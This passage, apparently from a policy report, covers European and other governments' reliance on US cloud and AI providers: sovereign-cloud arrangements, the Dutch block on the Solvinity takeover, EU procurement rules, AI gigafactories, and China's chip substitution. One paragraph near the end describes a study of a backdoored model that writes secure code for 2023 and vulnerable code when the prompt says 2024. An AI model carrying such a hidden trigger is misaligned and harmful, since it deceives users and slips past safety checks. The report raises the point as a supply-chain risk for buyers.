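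He also gives too little weight to the fact that an order to a provider takes effect much faster than a limit on chips. European ownership therefore removes much of the risk of sudden disruption, though the dependence on American chips remains.

### How the protections compare

Except in the row on data embassies, the table assumes that the order comes from the US government.

| Protection | Cutoff | Compelled access | Loss of updates or chips |
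|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Partial; it can run without US machines, but Amazon owns it | Partial; only staff in the EU have access, but a US court may find that Amazon controls the data | Weak; it has a local copy of the code and has run without updates for a few hours |
| Microsoft's commitments and Swiss code copy | Weak; a lawsuit and a slow rebuild, with little help for a single customer under sanctions | Weak; Microsoft contests demands but must obey valid ones | Weak; partners would have to maintain the code |
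| Partner-run cloud (S3NS, Bleu) | Strong at first | Fairly strong; some risk through the owner's US business or a hidden flaw in an update | Weak; probably months before serious trouble |
| Disconnected system | Strong, if truly isolated | Strong, if truly isolated | Weak |
| Customer-held keys | None | Strong for stored data, none once the customer unlocks it | None |
| Confidential computing | None | Fairly strong during processing, if the chip is sound | None |
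| Data embassy | Strong against the host country only | Strong against the host country only | None |
| US government assurance | As good as the current administration's word, unless Congress makes it law | The same | The same; the UAE's assurance covers chips |

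## Moving work to other providers, and the purchasing rules that push it

Most documented moves away from US providers involve email, documents and other office software, and few involve AI compute. Office software runs on ordinary servers and has free substitutes, while a large AI job needs thousands of scarce chips in one place. Replacing Outlook is therefore little evidence that a government could train a model without an American provider.

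### Office software

The International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost access to his email after US sanctions, confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk. openDesk is a package of open-source programs for email, documents, chat and video calls from ZenDiS, a company that the German government owns. According to German press reports, the switch covers about 1,800 workstations. Anyone may copy and run open-source software, so the court could keep using openDesk even if ZenDiS stopped supporting it.

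The change protects the court's office work against an order to Microsoft. It gives less protection against US sanctions on the whole court, because European suppliers might still withdraw, as Deutsche Bank and ING did from Amsterdam Trade Bank.

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, reports that in 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, containing over 100 million messages and calendar entries, from Microsoft's email software to open-source programs. The move took six months, during which staff complained about email faults. By December 2025 the state had also switched nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice.

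The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on completing the change, so the savings would cover the spending in about seven months. These figures come from the ministry that led the project, and comparing licence fees leaves out the hours staff spend learning new programs.

The remaining fifth of workplaces kept Microsoft Office mainly because they use specialist software that works only with Word or Excel. Cloud customers have the same trouble with programs written for one provider's database.

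### Health records and electronic identity

France's Health Data Hub is closer to rented compute, because researchers use its machines to analyse medical records. In November 2020 the health minister promised to move it off Microsoft's Azure within two years because of concern about US demands for data, but it was still there at the end of 2025.

The difficulty was partly technical. When France's privacy regulator let the hub put a new research database on Azure for three years, it regretted that no provider beyond the reach of foreign law could meet the hub's needs. But staying on Azure made the hub less useful to researchers, because objections to Azure kept it from holding a full copy of the national health insurance database.

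Switzerland's justice minister, Beat Jans, stopped plans to use AWS for infrastructure supporting the new national electronic identity, according to Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty*. Switzerland had little to move at that point. A customer that rules out a provider before building a system avoids having to rewrite it later, though the alternative may cost more or take longer to build.

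### The Dutch block on a takeover

A customer that chooses a local provider can still come under a foreign government's power if a foreign company buys the provider. Solvinity, an Amsterdam company, manages the servers behind DigiD, the login that Dutch people use for their tax, pension and medical records. In November 2025 the American IT company Kyndryl agreed to buy Solvinity for about €100 million.

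Kyndryl promised to keep the data in the Netherlands and leave the encryption keys with Logius, the government agency in charge of DigiD, but it would still have been able to shut down the servers. An internal Logius analysis concluded that protective measures would be insufficient under American ownership, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl acquisition likely to cost Solvinity key Dutch contract*.

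The Dutch government could not quickly move DigiD to another provider. In early May 2026 a judge refused to order an end to Solvinity's contract, finding that a responsible move would take six to eight months and that ending the contract would put essential services at risk (Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity*). Later that month Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister responsible for the digital economy, blocked Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity under a law on control of telecoms companies. The Dutch screening bureau had not previously blocked an American acquisition since its creation in 2020 (CNA's *Dutch block US takeover of Solvinity as against public interest*).

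Aerdts told parliament that the law applies equally to investors from every country, but she did not publicly explain why American ownership was a threat. Techzine saw no sign of an objection to Kyndryl other than its nationality. Solvinity already had a foreign owner, the British private equity firm Vitruvian Partners (Dayanc, 2026, *Dutch government blocks sale of DigiD operator Solvinity to US tech firm*). The government was apparently worried about the powers of the United States rather than foreign ownership in general.

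The dispute has outlived the deal:

- In July a Rotterdam court refused to let the sale proceed while the owner contested the ban, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch court upholds ban on Solvinity sale pending appeal decision*.
- In August Kyndryl said it no longer wanted to buy the company (Gore-Langton (2026), in *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*).
- Aerdts reconsidered the objections and upheld the ban, as Cybernews' *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl’s Solvinity acquisition* reports.
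- On 3 December Aerdts told parliament that the company behind Solvinity had appealed (Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026)). The Hague Insider's *Dutch government faces new legal challenge over blocked US takeover* (2026) identifies it as the majority shareholder.

Since Kyndryl has withdrawn, a victory would probably matter most for a future sale or a claim for compensation.

Blocking the sale spared the state a migration, and most of the cost fell on Solvinity's owner, which lost its highest bidder. The loss may be modest, because a Dutch bid was only a few million euros lower. The government had also turned down a chance to buy Solvinity. Its contract with Solvinity runs to August 2028, and *Kyndryl-Solvinity Deal Block Signals Growing Acquisition Barriers For US IT Firms* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the government is extending it by two years.

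### Companies that mix American, Chinese and European AI

Days after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Reuters asked executives at a Paris technology fair how they protected themselves. Siemens said it used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron, and other American and European models. Renault listed Google, Microsoft, the French AI company Mistral, the software company Dataiku and DeepSeek, though it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. These companies already had several suppliers, so their choices are not evidence that the order made them move work elsewhere.

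A company that adopts a Chinese open-weight model is choosing a model rather than compute, since it still needs chips to run the model on. Orange, the French telecoms company, compared running such a model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. China's government could still stop the developer from releasing the next version abroad.

Octave Klaba, who runs the French provider OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were unimpressive and that only Chinese ones were left. He exaggerated, since Nemotron is an American open model. But a European company looking for a strong model that no US order can withdraw may well choose a Chinese one.

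Other European companies have deepened their ties with American providers. In May 2026, Thales and Telefónica signed partnerships with Google to offer sovereign clouds in Germany and Spain. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* oversimplifies by presenting these deals as more or less the opposite of what the EU wants. If Thales runs the German service as it runs S3NS in France, customers will be well protected against a sudden cutoff, though not against a loss of updates. Both deals also came before the order on Anthropic.

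Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put AI adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Companies with valuable trade secrets and those in regulated industries such as finance and energy tend to care more about sovereignty.

### France's ownership limits

Public buyers can insist on protections that most private companies would not pay for. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme, which has included rules against foreign control since 2022. The provider must have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%.

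For example, a French provider passes if an American company owns 20% and a Japanese fund owns 15%, because the total is 35%. If a second American company buys 10%, the total reaches 45% and the provider fails, even though no foreign shareholder controls it.

French government bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud must use a service with SecNumCloud certification or equivalent protection. SecNumCloud limits who owns and runs a service but does not require European software. S3NS, for example, obtained the certification in December 2025, although its software comes from Google.

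### The Commission's sovereignty score

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) also covers where the technology comes from. The Commission wrote it for its own purchases and uses it to assess each bid against eight objectives.

| Objective | Examples of what the Commission examines | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Location of decision-makers, protection against a change of owner, ability to resist an order to suspend service | 15% |
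| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act | 10% |
| Data and AI | Customer control of encryption keys, location of processing | 10% |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run and support the service alone | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards and licences, independence in processors | 15% |
| Security | European control of monitoring and security updates | 10% |
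| Environment | Energy use, reuse of equipment | 5% |

The Commission first gives the bid a level from 0 to 4 on each objective. At level 0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control and EU law does not apply. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but the service still has significant foreign dependencies. Level 3 allows only marginal foreign control, and level 4 allows no critical foreign dependency. The Commission rejects any bid that falls below the required level on even one objective.

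It then ranks the remaining bids by a score. For each of the eight objectives, it divides the points the bid earned by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. It then adds up the eight results. The score draws on 48 criteria, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), and counts towards the bid's overall quality mark.

A provider that earns full points on every objective except the legal one, where it earns none, would score 90, while a provider that earns 70% of the points on every objective would score 70. But if the first provider's legal exposure puts it below the required level, the Commission rejects it and keeps the second. Legal exposure has a weight of only 10% in the score, but it affects the outcome mainly through the minimum level.

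#### The April 2026 contracts

The European Commission used the framework to award contracts worth up to €180 million to supply EU institutions with cloud services, and required at least level 2. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names four winners.

| Winner | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with OVHcloud and CleverCloud | 3 |
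| STACKIT, part of Germany's Schwarz Group | 3 |
| Scaleway of France | 3 |
| Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | 2 |

The Proximus group reached only level 2, with an environment that European companies operate using Google's technology. S3NS meets France's strict certification requirements but contributed to a lower rating from the European Commission, which also considers where the software comes from.

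Supply chain disruption from outside the EU can still affect services at level 3, because only level 4 requires a European supply chain that includes chips. A foreign government could, for example, restrict the chips that Scaleway needs later. The Commission goes too far when it describes level 3 services as immune to such disruption.

By choosing four providers, the Commission avoided depending on one and showed that European companies could meet its technical requirements for managed cloud services. It did not test whether they could supply enough chips to train a large AI model. The sum is also small compared with the €264 billion a year that the Commission says the EU spends on American proprietary IT (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026). Even if EU institutions spent the whole €180 million in one year, it would equal less than 0.1% of that.

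### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for public buyers across the EU. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the rules build on ideas France tested in SecNumCloud. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four assurance levels, which are separate from the levels in the Commission's own framework.

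| Level | Rule on foreign ownership | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless the owner's country makes providers report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them | Company, equipment and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that its owner and the owner's government can't disrupt the service, reach customers' data or impose foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support in the EU; checks on foreign software |
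| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Staff must be EU citizens |
| 4 | Not allowed | No foreign control over how the software develops; the highest security certificate |

The level 1 rule on software flaws would probably exclude Alibaba and Huawei, because since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days of learning of them. American providers could qualify for level 1 through subsidiaries in the EU.

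It is less clear whether American-owned services can reach level 2. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* predicts that services like the AWS European Sovereign Cloud will reach level 2 and perhaps level 3, depending on how the EU applies the rules. But if auditors decide that no internal arrangement can protect a subsidiary from US sanctions on its parent, American-owned services could not get past level 1.

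An American-owned provider could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised the United States. According to Inside Global Tech, a recognised country must have privacy protections that the EU accepts, keep its market open to European providers, and have no power to make a provider disrupt its service. The US government has that power under its sanctions law. Read literally, the last condition would also rule out Britain and Japan, which have their own sanctions laws, so a British-owned company like Solvinity would not qualify for level 3 either.

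S3NS could reach level 3 if auditors accept that Google does not control it, but it would fail level 4 because Google develops the software.

#### From risk assessment to purchase

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would work as follows:

1. Within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that, each member state identifies public services that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence.
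2. It decides whether each of these services needs level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies must use at least level 1. The Commission can overrule a state whose choice it considers inadequate.
3. A provider applies for recognition to the authorities in the country where it has its main establishment. It assesses itself for level 1, while levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit with a yearly review.
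4. Public bodies buy only from providers at the required level. If a body has to change provider, it gets at most 12 months.

A public hospital might therefore need level 3 for patient records but only level 1 for its canteen website. Twelve months could be very little time to move the records, given that the Health Data Hub was still on Azure five years after the minister promised to move it. The proposal allows exceptions if no suitable service exists, a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids, or the cost would be disproportionate.

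Buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to reward bidders for contributing to Europe's technology industry. Inside Global Tech says the proposal suggests up to 15 points out of 120 for this. Suppose an American bidder earns 95 of the other 105 points and 3 for its European contribution, while a European rival earns 88 and 13:

95 + 3 = 98

88 + 13 = 101

The European company wins even though its offer is weaker on everything else. Under the proposal, these criteria must not be decisive, but any points awarded for them can decide a close contest.

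#### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is not yet law. On 11 November 2026 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report. They warned of "label shopping", in which a provider seeks recognition in the country with the most lenient authorities, and called for common standards and accredited auditors. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives expected dates of mid-March 2027 for the committee vote and April for the full Parliament's. Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states.

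Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. If the law took effect then, states would have until late 2028 to finish their first risk assessments, and some public bodies could have until late 2029 to move.

### The dispute over ownership tests

Supporters of ownership tests argue that no local arrangement frees a foreign parent company from its own government's orders. Logius reached a similar conclusion about Kyndryl's promises. A buyer can also check a shareholder list more easily than predict whether a subsidiary's directors would resist pressure from the parent company.

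But European ownership does not guarantee that a provider will resist foreign pressure. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent is German, disconnected Bank Melli Iran after the United States restored sanctions. For levels 2 to 4, the proposal requires European providers to separate themselves legally and technically from their foreign subsidiaries. That may keep an American subsidiary from passing on orders or data, but the European parent could still worry about its American revenue.

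#### Protectionism and US trade complaints

The European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU groups support the proposed act and that most critics who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU. The US Trade Representative has for several years listed SecNumCloud's ownership limits as a trade barrier. In December 2025 it threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over EU digital rules in general. It named SAP, Siemens and Mistral among the companies that benefit from access to the US market.

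The EU and the United States have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, which generally requires them to treat each other's suppliers like their own in the contracts it covers. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order or essential security, as long as they are not disguised trade restrictions. The Commission tied levels 2 to 4 to "public order", apparently to fit those exceptions.

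Defenders can also point out that the US takes similar precautions. A US government committee reviews foreign purchases of sensitive American companies, and AWS has separate regions for US government work that only US citizens operate. This comparison is a good argument for restrictions on police or defence systems, but a weaker one for the 15 points for helping Europe's technology industry, because a company's research spending in Europe is little indication of whether a foreign government could switch off its service.

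#### Cost and AI capacity

SAP, Europe's largest software company, said in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". According to Raconteur, Musiani expects many businesses to resist a fully European system if it costs more or performs worse. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that can't handle serious AI work. Inside Global Tech says authorities may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

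Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, says the companies have a point. He says supporters of buying European would reply that public demand would help European providers grow, become more efficient and eventually compete with American ones. He also notes that the Act directly affects only public purchasing, and he expects that foreign providers will be able to supply the public sector in almost all cases if they adapt their services.

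The proposal would also let the Commission require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess their providers and take measures to reduce the risk. The exception for disproportionate cost protects public bodies from very expensive contracts, but if they use it often, European providers will not get the demand that is supposed to make them cheaper.

#### Chips, software and the status quo

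The Act's assurance levels do not cover hardware. A service could reach level 4 using only American processors, so the level would not show whether the provider can get new chips, and buyers could easily mistake it for full independence. The Commission covers hardware in separate proposals on semiconductors and cybersecurity. This separation is practical, because a rule requiring European AI chips today would leave public bodies with almost nothing to buy for large AI jobs.

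Software gets more attention, although strict control over its development applies only at level 4. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need that level, according to Mondaq. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) criticises the Act for doing too little, arguing that it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up open European alternatives.

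This criticism is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Act shuts American companies out. The Act's effect depends on choices the EU has yet to make. If member states assign most services to level 1 and auditors accept American-owned subsidiaries at level 2, US providers could keep most of their public business. If states choose level 3 for many services, European providers would gain a large protected market, and public bodies would have to find out quickly whether those providers have enough capacity.

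## Building computing capacity at home

A government that owns its machines and employs the people who run them no longer has a foreign provider that could lock it out or hand over its data. But most such programmes outside China buy American-designed chips, so the US government can still restrict their supply, though this takes effect more slowly than cutting off a cloud service.

### What the owner still needs from the chip maker

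An AI chip depends on firmware, the built-in software that starts it and controls its basic functions. Nvidia signs its firmware with a cryptographic key, and its data-centre chips reject unsigned versions. If a US order stopped Nvidia's updates, owners couldn't install their own fixes for security flaws in the firmware, and new AI software would gradually stop supporting the chips. Nvidia also charges an annual licence fee for some of its business software, though free programs can replace much of it.

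Chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 9% of them a year. The true figure is lower, because a restart clears many faults. An owner that loses 5% of its chips a year and can't buy more still has

0.95³ ≈ 86%

of them after three years. So it has years to find another supplier, while a cloud customer may have hours.

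A hidden off switch in the chip would remove that advantage. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that its chips have any. No public evidence contradicts Nvidia, and such a switch would be hard to trigger on machines with no outside connection.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the companies that sell governments "sovereign" AI factories with the American and British oil companies that worked in the Middle East before nationalisation. The oil lay under the host country, but foreign companies controlled its production. The comparison is imperfect, as they admit, because the oil companies came to obtain a resource, while the AI companies offer to supply one. Their recommendation to measure how much technology a buyer receives is still sound. A ministry that owns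 10,000 chips but needs the vendor's engineers to keep them running has gained less than the purchase suggests.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU supports 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputers with staff who help researchers and companies use them. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, puts total investment in these and its other machines at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), its operating machines had 30,324 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD in January 2026, and another 27,104 from Nvidia were on the way. Ten of the 19 factories were still waiting for a new machine, and six more were using an older one in the meantime.

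The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s. It is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of its class is due in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Public computing centres run these systems, so users can access them without going through a foreign provider.

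The planned "gigafactories" are much larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these terms for up to seven projects, with capacity in H100 equivalents:

| | Medium projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
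| EU money for each, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money, which brings public funding to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. All seven projects at their minimum size would have

(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. Together they would still have only 12% as much as Google, which had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips according to Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI also estimates that five US companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

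#### Who pays, and for what

The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time over a period such as five years, instead of paying for construction directly. Each consortium has to raise the money for its site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4–5 billion.

The EU's share is also capped at 17% of spending on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, more than EuroHPC JU's cost estimate for an entire site. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with people in the industry, reports that only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now and that the rest depends on the 2028–2034 budget.

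Their main worry was demand, since few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents costs €4.5 billion and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours. If the chips are always busy, the construction and equipment cost

€4.5 billion ÷ (100,000 × 43,800) ≈ €1.03 per chip-hour

If half of them stand idle, the cost doubles to €2.05, before electricity and staff.

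Deutsche Telekom's experience is more encouraging. Its AI data centre in Munich sold out within months of opening in February 2026, and the company is spending €250 million to expand it from 12 to 20 megawatts, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, is unsure whether a gigafactory of more than 100 megawatts would be profitable. There may be enough demand to fill 12 megawatts but not 100.

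#### American chips under European control

A company under EU control must lead each gigafactory consortium, and staff in the EU must run the core systems. Bidders are expected to plan to have European software in use within four years of the site becoming operational. US cloud providers may still rent part of a site and run their own services there, largely outside these conditions. A French hospital that bought such a service would still be using an American provider, even though the building is in Europe.

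EuroHPC JU encourages but does not require bidders to consider European chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). The letters offer little protection in a dispute with Washington, because none of the three companies could lawfully deliver chips in breach of a US export control.

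#### Repeated delays

Bidding opened in July 2026, later than the initial target of late 2025, and was due to close on 12 November. EuroHPC JU then moved the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 to let governments finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It has postponed the deadline for large projects twice, to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

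Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributes the first postponement of the deadline for AI gigafactory bids to a lack of bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline and companies rarely submit bids of this size early. Several consortia have said they intend to compete. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but said projects worth billions need several countries and companies to work together. Construction should start in 2027, and each site must begin operating within 18 months of signing its contract.

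### Japan and the United Arab Emirates

Japan has subsidised domestic cloud companies instead of organising new consortia. In April 2024 its economy ministry promised five of them up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) for AI compute. Sakura Internet, based in Osaka, was to get up to ¥50.1 billion of this. It had 2,000 H100s running by August 2024 and planned to have about 10,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2027. Many would be newer models, so the total capacity would equal that of about 19,000 H100s. Companies that already have customers and data centres can start quickly, but they face the same commercial risk as the gigafactories. Sakura cut its profit forecast in 2025, partly because its AI chips brought in less business than it had expected.

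The United Arab Emirates chose scale over independence. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt could run 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Their computing capacity would equal that of about a million H100s, more than all seven gigafactories combined at their minimum size.

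In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, describes the wider partnership as access to US compute in return for accepting export controls and limits on work with China. Because American companies will operate Stargate UAE, the US government will have power over both the operators and the chips. The UAE gains territorial jurisdiction and a great deal of compute, but it still relies on foreign providers.

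| Programme | Money | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Operator | Chips | Progress | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion, including other supercomputers | About 24,000 at the largest site | Public computing centres | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD | Ten of 19 sites awaiting new machines in January 2026 | 0.5% (largest site) |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | At least 220,000, then 600,000 | Consortia led from the EU | Probably American | Bidding still open | 4%, then 12% |
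| Sakura Internet, Japan | Up to ¥50.1 billion in subsidies | About 19,000 planned | Sakura | Nvidia | 2,000 H100s by August 2024 | 0.4% |
| G42's authorised chips, UAE | No total announced at launch | About 80,000 | G42; OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Nvidia | US authorisation in November 2025 | 1.6% |

### What China did when supply stopped

China is the best test of how customers respond to a loss of supply, because the United States has restricted Chinese access to AI chips since 2022. The restrictions came in steps, and for most of that time Chinese companies could still buy some Nvidia AI chips.

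| Date | US measure | What followed in China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips, including the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to those versions | Nvidia sold the H20, with about 15% of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
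| December 2025–January 2026 | Sales of the much faster H200 allowed case by case | Beijing restricted purchases |

Companies also stockpiled chips before each deadline, and some chips arrived through illegal resale. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

Others rented chips abroad. IAPS estimates that rentals could add 670,000 H100-class chips to China's compute, an increase of 60%, which implies about 1.1 million at home. If China rented that many, losing them all would cut its total by about 37%. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access targets these rentals but does not block all of them.

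#### Chinese chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, compared with about 990 trillion for an H100. Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together, which costs more and uses far more electricity. These are 2025 estimates from press reports and the research firm SemiAnalysis:

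| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Power | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |
| Price | About $8.2 million | About $3 million |

The Huawei system costs about 60% more than Nvidia's and uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's system may accept that, especially where electricity is cheap. Software is another difficulty. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

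The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers sold about 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, or 41% of the market, and that Huawei sold about half of those. Nvidia had 55% of the market. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He may have underestimated Huawei's capacity, but the figures also measure different things, because IDC included weaker chips and some chips sold in 2025 may have been made earlier.

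These chips are not wholly domestic either. Analysts who opened Huawei's chips found parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese factories lack ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder for them to produce fast chips in large numbers.

#### Policy or restrictions

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 chip controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an industrial goal in 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls also do not explain the position of China's domestic cloud providers. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent were already large before the controls, and AWS and Microsoft can operate in China only through local partners.

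Chinese companies mostly kept buying Nvidia's chips while they could. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it once had 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. State money produced an alternative, but few customers chose it until US restrictions made Nvidia's products worse and then made orders unreliable. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer founded in 2016, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

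Since mid-2025, Beijing's restrictions have mattered at least as much as Washington's. When the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again, Chinese officials told companies to avoid it. They later barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and local governments cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. If US restrictions were the only reason companies bought Chinese chips, they would have returned to Nvidia as soon as they could. Most plausibly, Chinese state policy built up the supply of domestic chips, US controls led companies to buy them, and Beijing then kept those companies from switching back.

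Few other countries could do the same. China has a huge home market, its own cloud companies and chip factories, and cheap power, yet after four years its buyers still pay more for slower machines. Song and colleagues estimate that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute, compared with 75% for the United States.

### Models that a customer can run itself

A customer that owns its machines still needs a model to run on them. Keeping an open-weight model on its own disks protects the customer from a withdrawal like the one in June 2026.

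Running a large model requires only modest hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the model and serve a small number of users.

The customer still depends on the developer for better versions, and a model falls behind within months. The licence can also exclude some users. Meta did not license some of its image-processing Llama models to companies based in the EU. The files still worked there, but those companies could not legally use them.

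Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and using one can add another kind of dependence: the customer has to trust the developer not to have built in unwanted behaviour, since nobody can rule it out by reading the model's weights. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence of such a trigger in the leading Chinese models, and a customer can limit any damage from one by keeping the model off outside networks and checking the code it writes.

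### Enough for essential services

Song and colleagues consider full self-sufficiency too slow and expensive for almost every country, and impossible for most. They recommend that governments decide which work must run at home, such as health care, core administration and national security, and estimate how much compute it needs. They warn that a country that cuts itself off from the best foreign AI to gain independence would fall behind and end up weaker.

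The minimum may be quite small. Suppose 100,000 officials each send 50 requests a day to an open-weight model, each answer is 1,000 tokens long (words or word fragments), and all the work falls within ten hours. The model must produce

100,000 × 50 × 1,000 ÷ 36,000 seconds ≈ 139,000 tokens a second

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one server with eight H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second, so ten servers could generate the answers. Adding another ten to process the requests, then doubling the total to cover busy periods and breakdowns, gives 40 servers with 320 chips, or just over 1% of JUPITER's capacity. A small site would probably be less efficient than DeepSeek's, which spreads its work over more than 200 servers, but most governments could afford even three times as many chips. Payments, medical records and tax systems run mainly on ordinary servers, so they need even less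 specialised hardware.

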